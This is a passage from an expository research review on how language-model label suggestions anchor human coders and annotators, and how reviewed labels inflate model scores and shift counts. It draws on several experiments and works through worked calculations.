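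It is harder to tell whether the experts were anchored. Choi and colleagues reject the possibility that the experts simply found the model's labels accurate, because experts who saw no suggestions agreed with the model much less. But agreement would also be lower without suggestions if experts working alone overlook topics, as the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* overlooked labels. Some of the 27 extra topics that experts kept from every 100 suggestions may have corrected oversights and others may have been mistakes, but the experiment had no answer key or blind judge to tell them apart.

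### A second experiment, with school plans

Akter and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the study of Indian AI policy, adapted its design for education research. Six analysts read school improvement plans, in which Missouri principals set out their goals for the year and the data they would use to measure progress. The model was GPT-4o-mini. In the first stage, two analysts worked unassisted, two saw the model's list of topics, and two saw the list along with a warning about anchoring. All six read the same 11 plans, so differences between the analysts' lists could not come from differences between the texts.

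The unassisted pair agreed on 15 topics and the assisted pair on 8, the same number as the model. The unassisted list was finer-grained. For instance, it separated state assessments from local ones, while the assisted pair had a single topic, "School Assessment and Achievement".

The researchers counted 3 of the 8 assisted topics as overlapping with the model's list, compared with 4 of the 15 unassisted ones. The assisted share is larger but the number is smaller, so this is not much evidence of copying. However, the count seems strict. Three of the assisted pair's topics have exactly the same names as the model's, and two more are nearly identical. The pair wrote "School Assessment and Achievement" where the model had "Student Assessment and Achievement", and "Behavioral Interventions and Support" where the model had "Behavioral Interventions and Supports". Counting those two, 5 of the 8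 assisted topics overlap with the model's list.

In both experiments, the assisted pair's list was about half as long as the unassisted pair's. One pair of policy experts could have happened to prefer short lists, but chance is less likely to explain the same result with different people, a different subject and a different model. Still, the comparison includes only two assisted pairs and two unassisted pairs.

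In the second stage, analysts marked which of 13 agreed topics appeared in each section of 12 further plans. The results come from five of the analysts. When they saw the model's suggestions, their agreement with the model rose by about 19 percentage points, and the model's precision against their labels rose from 68% to 84%. Of every 100 topics that the model suggested, an unassisted analyst would have left out 32, and assisted analysts kept 16 of those, or half, the same share as for the policy experts. The match may be a coincidence, since both calculations are rough.

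The analysts' agreement with each other also rose, but the average kappas come from only two pairs of analysts who had coded the same plans. One pair's kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.72, and the other's rose from 0.65 to 0.69. Most of the increase therefore comes from the first pair, and some of it could be due to practice.

Unlike the policy experts, the analysts didn't save any time. In the second stage, they read 74 words a minute without suggestions and 71 with them, even though they had more practice by the time the suggestions appeared. In the first stage, the unassisted analysts averaged 384 seconds per plan, and the assisted analysts were less than two seconds faster. The researchers think the analysts used the time they might have saved to check the suggestions against their own judgement.

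The first-stage estimate is too imprecise to show whether suggestions saved time. Its standard error, a measure of how much a result would vary from one sample to another, was 133 seconds, so a 95% confidence interval runs from saving more than four minutes per plan to adding about as much. The length of the texts may also matter. The policy experts had hour-long transcripts, and highlighted passages may have helped them skim. A principal's list of goals takes little time to read, so most of the work is deciding what it is about, and a suggestion gives the analyst one more thing to decide on.

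### Why did the topic totals hardly change?

Akter and colleagues also tested whether suggestions changed how often analysts applied each of the 13 topics. They estimated the probability that an analyst would apply each topic to a section of a plan, adjusting for some plans mentioning a topic more than others. The probabilities for assisted and unassisted analysts never differed by more than about 5 percentage points, and no difference was statistically significant. The researchers conclude from this result that analysts were not relying on the model too much, but they also conclude from the agreement figures that the suggestions had anchored the analysts.

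These two findings are compatible because moving a label to different passages can change agreement without changing the label's frequency. Suppose Ana, the coder in the invented clinic study, gives the code *distance* to 50 of 100 passages when she works alone. The model also uses it 50 times, but only 25 of those passages are the same as hers. If she copied the model on every passage, half of her *distance* codes would be attached to different patients, and the total would still be 50.

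The experiment also had little chance of detecting any but large changes in how often analysts applied a topic. By a common rule of thumb, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that is 2.8 times its standard error. Unassisted analysts applied the topic of academic goals to 35% of sections, and the standard error was 7.9 percentage points. The true share would have had to fall to about 13% or rise to about 58% for the test to have that chance of detecting the change. For attendance, which unassisted analysts applied to 31% of sections, the change would have had to be 19 points. Many smaller changes would matter to someone studying school policy.

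The estimates show a pattern, though no single difference is significant. The table below adds up the estimates for some of the more common topics.

| Topic | Unassisted analysts | Assisted analysts | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic goals | 35% | 30% | 28% |
| Attendance | 31% | 27% | 19% |
| Professional development | 23% | 19% | 14% |
| Parent and community engagement | 20% | 16% | 11% |
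| Academic assessments | 20% | 21% | 17% |
| Topics per section, all 13 | 1.92 | 1.66 | 1.25 |

The model used almost every topic less often than the unassisted analysts did. For 10 of the 13 topics, the assisted analysts' estimate falls between the model's and the unassisted analysts'. Across all 13, the assisted analysts applied fewer topics per section than the unassisted analysts, and their total was about 40% of the way from the unassisted total to the model's. The separate tests for each topic do not assess this total, and the difference could be partly chance. The topics are also not independent, since an analyst in a hurry will probably use all of them less. Still, we would expect this result if analysts sometimes leave out a topic because the model did.

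In the policy experiment, the model applied too many labels by the experts' standards. Its precision and recall imply that unassisted experts applied roughly 75 labels for every 100 the model applied, and assisted experts about 90. In three of the four interviews, the unassisted expert used fewer labels than the model, and the assisted expert used more than the unassisted one. In the fourth, the unassisted expert used more labels than the model, and the assisted expert used fewer than the unassisted one. So experts seem to apply more labels when the model applies many and fewer when it applies few. The samples are small and neither team set out to test this pattern, but it would explain why suggestions could add topics in one project and remove them in another.

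### When the suggestions are a colleague's codes

An experiment must compare shared suggestions with private ones to find out how much of the agreement between two coders comes from sharing. *CoAIcoder* (Gao, Choo and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with 32 pairs of people. Its tool used a small text classifier, built with software for making chatbots, rather than a large language model. The classifier learned from the codes the participants typed and retrained about every 10 to 20 seconds. When a coder selected a passage and asked for help, the tool listed up to five existing codes, each with a confidence score. It could not suggest a code that neither person had written.

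All 64 participants were new to qualitative analysis and had about 15 minutes of training. Working separately, the two members of a pair made up codes for two transcripts of mock job interviews, each about 1,000 words long. They then met to agree on a codebook and applied it separately to a third transcript. There were eight pairs in each of four conditions:

- no suggestions
- a private model for each coder, trained only on that coder's codes
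- a shared model, with the second coder starting after the first had finished
- a shared model, with both coders working at the same time

| Condition | Kappa before discussion | Different codes before discussion | Different codes after discussion | Kappa on the third transcript | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0.16 | 14.9 | 6.0 | 0.51 | 57 |
| Private models | 0.16 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 0.65 | 55 |
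| Shared, one after the other | 0.31 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 0.53 | 49 |
| Shared, at the same time | 0.29 | 10.5 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 47 |

The private models did not change early agreement. That makes sense, because a coder who gets only her own codes back has no new reason to agree with her partner. With a shared model, early kappa nearly doubled and the pairs used about a third fewer codes. Compared with pairs without suggestions, the difference in kappa was significant for pairs who used a shared model at the same time, and the difference in the number of codes was significant for pairs who used it one after the other. The coders who took turns also finished the first two transcripts in 16 minutes instead of 19.

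The participants thought the suggestions came from an AI until the closing interview, so the second coder in a pair was reading the first coder's interpretation as if it were a machine's. One participant said of suggestions with high confidence scores that "subconsciously, I guess you might try to incorporate it". Another, who worked more slowly than their partner, felt biased because the code they would have written anyway kept appearing at the top of the list with a confidence of 0.9. They may well have ended up with the same codes without the suggestions, but they could no longer be sure which ones they had thought of independently.

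Gao and colleagues think the lower number of codes may mean lower quality, since two coders are meant to bring two perspectives. Differences in wording shouldn't explain the lower number, because two of the researchers grouped codes with the same meaning before counting them.

During discussion, however, the pairs without suggestions cut their codes from about 15 to 6, and afterwards the four conditions no longer differed significantly in number of codes or in agreement. The most common codes in the final codebooks were also much the same. Perhaps the coders with a shared model had only skipped ideas that they would have discarded during discussion. But with eight pairs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate, lasting loss. The researchers also replaced four pairs whose work did not meet their standards, and one of their grounds for exclusion was using extremely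 few codes, so they might have excluded a pair whose coding had been drastically narrowed by suggestions.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about experts and language models. Beginners may rely more on suggestions than experts do, and some participants said the list helped them understand what a code should look like. A language model can also suggest ideas that neither coder has had, which this classifier could not do. But two experts who review the same model's labels are in much the same position as the pairs who shared a model.

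### Tests with newer models

Later models make fewer mistakes, so it could be more sensible to follow their labels and more tedious to check them. Most of the 2026 evidence on how people respond to these models comes from projects with other aims.

*PIVOTSBench* (2026) tests how well AI models understand relationships between people in videos. To save effort, its makers had GPT-5 produce the first scores and then revised 25.3% of them by hand. For 35 of the 191 videos, they compared the revised scores with scores that people had produced without GPT-5, and found a kappa of 0.84. At least for those videos, this agreement limits how far GPT-5 can have pulled the scores away from what people would have given without it. The researchers point out that they can't distinguish accurate labels from anchored ones with this comparison.

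In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), one person saw a language model's labels for the whole dataset before coding it for the values that people wanted AI to have. A second person independently coded a tenth of the data. The two people agreed with a kappa of 0.49 on that sample, while agreement between human and model was 0.55.

The researchers warn that the model's labels may have contaminated the first coder's. Anchoring could make someone agree more with the model than with a colleague, but so could a colleague's unusual reading of the codebook. The researchers did find that the two people had stable but different interpretations of codes such as *Helpful* and *Customisation*. The first coder also applied codes less liberally than the model, so they did not simply copy its labels. Without codes that the same person made before seeing the model's, it is unclear whether anchoring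 affected their coding.

The most direct recent test with experts found almost no effect. In *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists worked from a language model's drafts to extract information from 893 pathology reports, such as the type of cancer and whether it had reached the edge of the removed tissue. They also labelled 196 of the reports without the drafts. Across many combinations of cancer type and question, the kappas from the two conditions differed by an average of 0.015, with a median difference of zero. The researchers concluded that the drafts did not systematically anchor the pathologists.

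Labelling these reports leaves much less room for interpretation than coding an interview does, because the answer is usually written somewhere in the report. Both pathologists were co-authors of the study. They labelled the same reports in both conditions, so they may have remembered some of their answers.

The average is also not very sensitive to anchoring when the model is nearly always right. The model tested, gpt-oss-20b, matched the final labels about 92% of the time. Suppose its drafts are wrong on 8 of every 100 answers and the pathologists leave half of those errors in place. That would be very poor reviewing, yet it would make only 4 labels in 100 wrong. The 92% may be too high, because the final labels came from the condition in which the pathologists saw the drafts.

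One item suggests that the specialists were willing to overrule the model. On whether the cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, the model's answers matched the final labels only 16.4% of the time. The model and the reference labels followed different conventions for reports that don't mention any spread, and a specialist probably notices a repeated error more easily than an occasional one among hundreds of correct answers.

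## What happens to the results when reviewed labels are treated as the truth?

Researchers mostly either count finished labels to find out how common a subject is or treat them as the right answers when scoring a model. If the labels started as a model's suggestions, any wrong ones that the reviewers left in place affect both the counts and the scores.

Researchers can easily end up scoring a model against its own suggestions. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had the language model DeepSeek-V3 mark which of 24 emotions and other impressions, such as *angry*, *funny* or *trustworthy*, a Polish text would evoke. Two annotators checked the labels on 40 texts and agreed with the model 70–80% of the time. When the researchers then hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the labels again for another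 160 texts. They reported agreement scores of about 0.8 between the model and each annotator as a sign that the model's judgements were close to people's. The slight drop in agreement with hidden labels is some reassurance, though the researchers don't say how large it was.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes two biases in medical research that can both affect a reviewed label. In diagnostic review bias, the doctor who interprets the reference scan already knows the result of the test under evaluation. In incorporation bias, that result forms part of the reference diagnosis, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. When a model's labels are reviewed, the reviewer knows the model's answer, and that answer becomes the reference unless she changes it.

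For tasks with one right answer per item, undercorrection and overcorrection determine how far the score is off. If *A* is the model's true accuracy, *u* the share of its errors that reviewers leave in place and *o* the share of its right answers that they change, then

measured accuracy = A(1 − o) + (1 − A)u

In the invented clinic study, the model was right on 77 of 100 passages. Ben changed 7 of those correct labels and kept 12 of the 23 wrong ones, so the model matches his labels on 70 + 12 = 82 passages. Treating his labels as the truth therefore overstates the model's accuracy by 5 points. Weaker models gain more. If reviewers keep half of all wrong labels and never change a right one, a model with 90% accuracy scores 95% and one with 50% accuracy scores 75%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20.

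### Crowd workers and the vaccine conversations

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara measured how reviewed suggestions affect both scores and counts. Their main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York City in 2022 about the help people had received during the pandemic and how they had decided whether to get vaccinated. Community workers had written a 20-code codebook for these conversations. Another 200 quotes, with a 41-code codebook, came from conversations before Boston's 2021 mayoral election.

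The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited annotators online. They report 410 annotators in one version of the paper and 350 in the abstract published in the conference proceedings. A code counted as a final label if at least three of a quote's five annotators chose it.

For the New York quotes, one group saw no suggestions. Three groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, each in a different format: a line of text below the quote, the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI, and highlights on the answer options. A fifth group saw text suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download. For the Boston quotes, the researchers compared GPT-4's text suggestions with no suggestions.

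The table shows how many of GPT-4's suggested labels for the New York quotes the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. The note about AI made little difference, which counts against automation bias as the main explanation, unless most people had already guessed the source. Highlighting produced the highest share of unanimous decisions, at 38%. At least three annotators chose 65% of the labels Llama suggested.

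Annotators can't have followed the text suggestions just to save clicks, because accepting a suggested code meant finding it among the answer options and ticking it, while ignoring it took no action. They may still have saved themselves some thinking, since following a suggestion could spare them from checking all 20 definitions in the codebook.

In one example from the New York data, a speaker praises a local organisation: "You come, you get jobs, a lot of places don't do that." GPT-4 suggested the code *Employers*. The codebook reserves that code for cases where a job or employer played a part in a health decision, and the quote mentions no such decision. A hurried reader may still accept the code because the quote mentions jobs.

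Annotators rated the suggestions as somewhat to very helpful, averaging 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2. In the New York conditions, annotators who saw suggestions felt that they understood the task and the community better, were more confident in their answers, and thought they could explain the community's concerns better. Three of these four ratings were also significantly higher with suggestions for the Boston data.

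The researchers checked whether people were still paying attention by including a few quotes for which nearly all annotators in an earlier round had agreed on a label. People failed 11.6% of these checks, with no significant difference between conditions. This suggests that annotators who saw suggestions still read the quotes, but someone can recognise an obvious case and still accept a doubtful suggestion on a harder one.

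Suggestions did not save time, although the researchers had predicted they would. Annotators averaged 54 seconds on a New York quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them. For the Boston quotes, the averages were 72 and 84 seconds. But the groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful and accurate the suggestions were for every quote, so the experiment can't show whether reviewing was slower than labelling from scratch. These ratings may also have affected the labels, because they made people think about the suggestions more than an ordinary review screen would.

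### A better score for the same model

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 as a developer might, treating the majority labels as correct. They calculated an F1 score for each of the 20 New York codes and averaged them. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

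Both calculations used the same GPT-4 labels and differed only in the reference labels. A research team would probably not let the model code thousands of quotes on its own if they found an F1 of 0.47, but they might if they found 0.79.

| Code | GPT-4's F1, unassisted reference | GPT-4's F1, reference from reviewed suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
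| Employers | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Stress, fear and uncertainty | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The score tended to rise most for codes on which GPT-4 and unassisted people had agreed least, as expected from the formula for accuracy. Developers also most need a warning about these codes.

The lower score isn't necessarily the true one. Crowd workers agreed only at a low to moderate level even without suggestions, and the suggestions may have reminded workers of codes they would have overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 and the crowd may have understood some codes differently. If GPT-4 interpreted *health education and support* more broadly, reviewers who accepted its suggestions adopted that interpretation too. There was no expert answer key, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from better labels and how much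 from copying, and a developer who has only the reviewed labels can't tell either.

### From 4 quotes to 19

The same shift can change what a study concludes about people. The New York codebook had three codes for personal motives in decisions about vaccination: not wanting to get the virus, wanting to get back to normal, and basing decisions on data. Unassisted annotators applied the data code to 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the three. Annotators who saw GPT-4's text suggestions applied it to 19, which tied it with the code for getting back to normal.

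If a health department used these counts to plan its next vaccination campaign, a count of 4 quotes about evidence would give it little reason to spend money on explaining the evidence, while a count of 19 would suggest that evidence matters as much to residents as getting their normal lives back. Both sets of labels came from people who had read every quote, so a report could truthfully call either one human-coded.

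The researchers chose this example to illustrate the risk, so most codes probably changed less. In the experiment with analysts of school improvement plans, no topic's frequency changed significantly, but the experiment could only have detected large changes. Rare codes are especially easy to inflate, because a model that wrongly applies one to even a small share of the texts can add more false cases than there were true ones.

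### Two parsers and three sets of right answers

Schroeder and colleagues scored each language model only against labels that people had produced by reviewing that model's own suggestions. They could not tell whether a model's score also rises when people review another model's suggestions instead. If it does, some of the gain must come from something the models have in common. Berzak and colleagues made this comparison with parsers in 2016.

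The task was to mark the grammar of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each word, annotators gave its word class, the word it depends on (its head) and its relation to that word. In "you need help", for example, one reviewer changed "help" from a verb to a noun and made it the object of "need". The main score is the share of words whose head and relation both match the reference.

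The annotators were five students of linguistics with two months of training and several months of experience on the same kind of essays. For each sentence, the researchers assigned their roles at random:

- One labelled the sentence from scratch.
- One reviewed those labels.
- One reviewed the output of a parser called Turbo.
- One reviewed the output of a parser called RBG.
- One judged the three results wherever they differed.

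The reviewers did not know whether the labels came from a person or a program. They also had to mark every word as approved or corrected, which made it harder to approve a label by accident.

| Reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's labels, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers tie when scored against the labels that started with a person, but the parser that supplied the first labels wins clearly when scored against either of the other sets. The starting labels must have caused the difference, since the sentences and the pool of reviewers were the same and the work was assigned at random.

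On average, a parser scored 6.35 points higher on labels reviewed from its own output than on labels first produced by a person. It scored 2.47 points higher even when the reviewers had started from the other parser's output, which reflects a bias toward patterns the two parsers share. The remaining 3.88 points appeared only when the reviewers had started from the parser's own output, so they reflect a bias toward that specific parser.

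These gains don't show that the labels got worse, but the blind judges helped to settle that question. They preferred the person-based labels to those reviewed from Turbo's output in 62–64% of disagreements, depending on the type of label, and to those reviewed from RBG's output in 57–61%. Separating the approved labels that only one parser produced from those that both produced makes the result clearer.

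| Label that the reviewer approved | Judges preferred the person-based word class | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Turbo produced it | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| Only RBG produced it | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Both parsers produced it | 52% | 58% | 52% |

When a reviewer approved a label that only one parser had produced, and it differed from the label based on a person's annotation, the judges usually thought the reviewer had missed a mistake. When both parsers had produced the label, the judges were split almost evenly. The shared bias therefore raised the parsers' scores without visibly making the labels much worse. Berzak and colleagues suggest that people could review the labels on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch.

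The judges came from the same small team as the annotators and had attended the same weekly meetings, so they may have favoured their colleagues' way of solving difficult cases. More work had also gone into the person-based labels, which one person wrote and another checked, while the parser's output had only one reviewer.

The extra work may explain why a later experiment found no loss of quality. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) gave four annotators similar work on Czech sentences and compared one person correcting a parser's output with one person labeling from scratch. The corrected labels were 95.0% accurate and the labels from scratch 94.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Working from scratch took nearly 1.7 times as long. Annotators agreed with each other more when they corrected the parser, and the researchers think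 its output had influenced them. Their parser was also stronger, having scored about 91% on similar sentences, whereas the two English parsers scored about 82% on the learners' essays.

Mikulová and colleagues made their answer key by comparing four people's labels for each text and resolving the differences. Two of the four had corrected the parser's output, and two had worked from scratch. A parser mistake could therefore stay hidden only if both people working from scratch had also made it, which should be uncommon. Together, the two studies suggest that one person correcting a good parser can do about as well as one person working from scratch, but that a label made by a person and then checked is better than a corrected label from a weaker parser.

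Relying on agreement between language models is riskier than relying on agreement between parsers. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other on the New York codes with an F1 of 0.62, but neither reached 0.5 against labels from unassisted people. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) also found that language models agreed more with each other than with manual labels. Two models that learned from much the same text may misread a code in the same way, and their agreement would then make the misreading look well supported.

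### Does the best system still win?

People who build or buy systems often care more about which system ranks first than about exact scores. The parser experiment shows that reviewed labels can change which system ranks first when one of the competitors supplied the suggestions. The Text Retrieval Conference, an annual comparison of search systems organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides evidence from a case where none of the compared systems supplied the labels.

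*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) analysed 77 entries to the 2024 conference. Professional assessors graded how relevant each retrieved passage was to a search query. They worked without a model on some queries. For the others, GPT-4o removed the passages it labelled irrelevant, and the assessors reviewed its grades for the rest. The researchers ranked the entries by the assessors' grades and again by GPT-4o's own, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

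Within single queries, the average tau rose from 0.55 without a model to 0.72 when the assessors saw GPT-4o's grades. Some of this rise may come from GPT-4o removing passages, because tau was 0.62 when it removed passages but the assessors did not see its grades. Tau for the overall ranking, which averages about 30 queries, hardly changed. It was 0.89 without the model and 0.87 when the assessors saw its grades. So the assessors probably moved toward the model on individual passages, but not in a way that consistently favoured particular entries. The conditions used different queries, so small differences are hard to interpret.

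Assessors at the same conference also judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI-written answer. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) found in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that assessors matched GPT-4o on 56% of judgements when they worked from scratch and on 72% when they saw its label, though the two sets of judgements again covered different queries. The higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that quality fell. A new judge, working from scratch, reassessed 537 of the cases in which an assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. This judge chose GPT-4o's label more often than the assessor's, by 51% to 31% among cases from unassisted work and by 52% to 37% among those from reviewed work. Some assessors had evidently missed supporting information in the middle or at the end of a passage.

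If GPT-4o was often right where unassisted assessors disagreed with it, showing assessors its labels may have corrected some of their mistakes. But the new judge saw only disagreements. An assessor who accepts a wrong label agrees with GPT-4o, so this kind of check cannot find the errors that anchoring would cause. To look for those errors, the researchers would have had to sample the agreements as well.

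### Why more reviewers don't solve the problem

Five people labelled every New York quote, yet GPT-4's suggestions had a strong effect on the majority decision. A majority vote is good at removing mistakes that annotators make independently. If one annotator misses a sentence and another misreads a definition, the other three will usually outvote each of them. But when all five see the same wrong suggestion, they tend to make the same mistake.

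In this invented example, a code doesn't apply to a passage, but each person has a 30% chance of applying it anyway when working without suggestions. If a model suggests the code, the chance rises to 60%. The table shows how often the wrong code ends up in the data if people decide separately.

| Chance that one person applies the wrong code | Majority of 5 applies it | Majority of 25 applies it |
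|---|---|---|
| 30%, without the suggestion | 16% | 2% |
| 60%, with the suggestion | 68% | 85% |

The suggestion doubles each reviewer's error rate, but it makes a wrong majority vote about four times as likely with five reviewers and dozens of times as likely with 25. When a wrong suggestion persuades more than half of reviewers, adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to keep it.

The same arithmetic helps explain why the crowd workers seem to have been more easily influenced than the experts in the previous section. If GPT-4's suggestions had all been equally persuasive, the share chosen by a majority would have risen from about 40% to 84% if each person had chosen 70% of them instead of 45%. Each person would then have adopted a little under half of the suggestions they would otherwise have rejected, which is close to what the experts did. This estimate is rough because the suggestions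 clearly weren't equally persuasive. If they had been, all five unassisted annotators would have chosen the suggested label about 2% of the time, but they did so 8% of the time.

Political theorists have studied the same problem in juries. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real jurors aren't independent in the way the theorem requires, because they all base their votes on the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. This is compatible with the table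 above because the table covers only a passage with a persuasive wrong suggestion. Over a whole dataset, the individual mistakes that extra reviewers remove may still outnumber the shared ones they reinforce.

Measuring agreement between the reviewers won't reveal the problem either, because reviewers who follow the same model suggestions agree more often. To detect a shared error, a project needs some labels from people who did not see the suggestions.

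### Statistical corrections need unassisted labels

Statisticians have developed ways to use a model's labels without assuming that they are right. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two of them, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. In both, the model labels the whole dataset, people label a smaller part, and the researchers use the differences to correct the final estimate. For a simple percentage, the correction can take this form:

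corrected share = model's share in the whole dataset + (people's share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Suppose a model gives the code *distance* to 30% of 10,000 interview passages, and to 30% of a random sample of 500 of them. People who label the sample without seeing the model's suggestions give the code to 20%. The corrected estimate for the whole dataset is 30 + (20 − 30) = 20%.

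Now suppose that, to save time, people review the model's labels on the sample instead. They remove half of the excess and end up with 25%. The corrected estimate becomes 30 + (25 − 30) = 25%, so the correction removes only half of the model's error. The confidence interval doesn't reflect the remaining error, because it accounts for chance differences between samples of 500 passages, but not for the kind of error that reviewers consistently leave in place.

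## How do coders' reactions differ between people and change over time?

The calculations above use a single average for the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers leave in place. That share may differ considerably between reviewers, and it may change over the weeks as a reviewer comes to trust the suggestions more or less. If reviewers check less carefully as a project goes on, the accuracy of their first hundred labels will overestimate the accuracy of the thousands that follow.

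Two of the experts who coded the interviews about Indian AI policy seemed to grow more comfortable with the model's labels over time. Choi and colleagues asked all four experts to think aloud as they worked, while two research assistants took notes. The two who could see the model's topics at first questioned why they were so general, but later found that many matched their own thinking. They still complained that the model reacted too strongly to particular words and produced labels that were too broad, and both stressed that a person had to refine its output.

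Remarks from two people can't establish that experts drift toward a model. We would expect growing comfort from someone who is slowly becoming anchored, but also from someone who has checked thirty labels and found most of them sound. People also tend to feel surer of any unfamiliar task after a few hours. To tell anchoring from these other causes, the researchers would have needed to spread known errors through the interviews and check whether the experts caught fewer of them later on.

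The experts' questionnaires don't show growing trust either. Before the study, one of the four expected to trust the model's recommendations slightly, two were neutral and one expected to trust them to some extent. Afterwards the distribution of answers was the same. One expert had expected to be moderately confused, and two said afterwards that they had been. Choi and colleagues report slight improvements in trust and reliability and less confusion, but of these three only the reliability ratings improved, because one fewer expert gave a low rating. All four preferred to work with the model's recommendations, both before and after the study.

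Some experts' labels moved much further toward the model's than others' did, but each expert coded different interviews with and without suggestions, so the variation may be due to the interviews as much as to the experts.

### Does a bad start make people suspicious?

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues is better suited to these questions, because it had 2,784 participants and the researchers had planted the errors themselves. The participants were crowd workers in the United States. Each saw ten tables from company reports, together with a figure for the company's emissions in a particular year "according to the AI", and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The planted errors imitated mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table. The researchers randomly varied three things:

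- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- People who called a figure wrong either had to type in the right one or could simply move on.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the other seven tables counted toward the scores, and four of them came with a wrong figure.

People who began with three wrong figures did not accept fewer of the later ones. None of the scores differed meaningfully between the two groups, even after Beck and colleagues excluded people who gave the same answer for all ten tables. The researchers suggest that people may have arrived with beliefs about AI that three examples could not change, or that they judged each figure afresh. It's also possible that many people didn't notice that the first three figures were wrong, so the errors didn't make them suspicious.

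The result is reassuring for anyone worried about an unlucky first page, but it doesn't rule out slower changes. The ten tables took about nine minutes on average, whereas coding a set of interviews can take weeks. The software also didn't record the order in which each person saw the last seven tables, so the researchers couldn't check whether people became less careful between the fourth and the tenth. People sped up from an average of 71 seconds per table on the first three to 48 seconds on the rest, but everyone started with the same three tables, which may have been harder to read.

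The bonus made no meaningful difference. Perhaps people were already trying their best, or perhaps a small prize for one person in ten was not worth the extra effort. Payments for accuracy didn't weaken the anchoring effect in the wheel-of-fortune experiment either.

### What happens when a correction takes more work?

Having to type in the right figure led people to correct less, as we would expect if they were saving effort. They accepted more wrong figures, but they also changed fewer right ones. The abstract mentions only the increase in accepted errors, and describes it as reduced engagement. Overall, the people who had to type corrections were slightly more accurate, judging 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% in the other group (p = 0.028).

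That difference amounts to one extra correct judgement for every seven people. It disappeared in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent on the task. The regression still showed fewer corrections and less overcorrection, so the requirement probably changed which mistakes people made but had little effect on how many.

These changes left accuracy the same, which suggests that people weren't just accepting more figures blindly. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so accuracy would have fallen if people had become equally more willing to accept right and wrong figures. For accuracy to stay the same, the overcorrection rate must have fallen by about a third more than the undercorrection rate rose. This may be because people who must type in the right figure have to look for it, and sometimes find that it is the one they were about to reject.

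The scores don't measure the quality of the corrections. The researchers counted a judgement as correct if someone called a wrong figure wrong, even if they replaced it with another wrong figure. In a real project, that replacement would end up in the data.

Where this effect is a problem, Beck and colleagues recommend having some people judge the suggestions and others correct the ones that were flagged. The people who judge would then have no reason to avoid finding a mistake, because they wouldn't have to correct it. In interview coding, a second person would have to reread the passage, so the project would lose some of the time the model was supposed to save.

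### Do people who like AI miss more of its mistakes?

The clearest differences in the emissions experiment were between people with different attitudes to AI. A week before the task, the researchers surveyed 3,187 people about AI and automation. They divided the 1,230 who later completed the task into four groups by how favourable their answers were. The two less favourable groups changed more correct figures than the other groups, but they also accepted fewer wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was higher. The link between favourable attitudes and missed errors remained in the regression.

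Age mattered too. People aged 35 or over corrected more and missed fewer errors than younger people did.

The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so scepticism about AI may not itself have made people more accurate. People who are wary of AI might also be more careful with tables. Only 44% of the participants had taken the survey. The rest, whom the researchers recruited later, performed about as well as the people who favoured AI. They are probably more like the annotators an ordinary project would hire, so those annotators may also be less accurate than the sceptics.

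The experiment also gave sceptics an advantage, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic accepts 30% of wrong suggestions and changes 30% of right ones, while an enthusiast accepts 45% of wrong suggestions and changes 15% of right ones. With four wrong suggestions out of seven, the sceptic judges 70% correctly and the enthusiast 68%. If the model were right nine times out of ten, the sceptic would still score 70%, but the enthusiast would score 82%. So the finding that sceptics miss fewer errors should be more likely to hold for more accurate models than the finding that sceptics judge more suggestions correctly overall.

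What the mistake was about mattered far more than anything the researchers varied:

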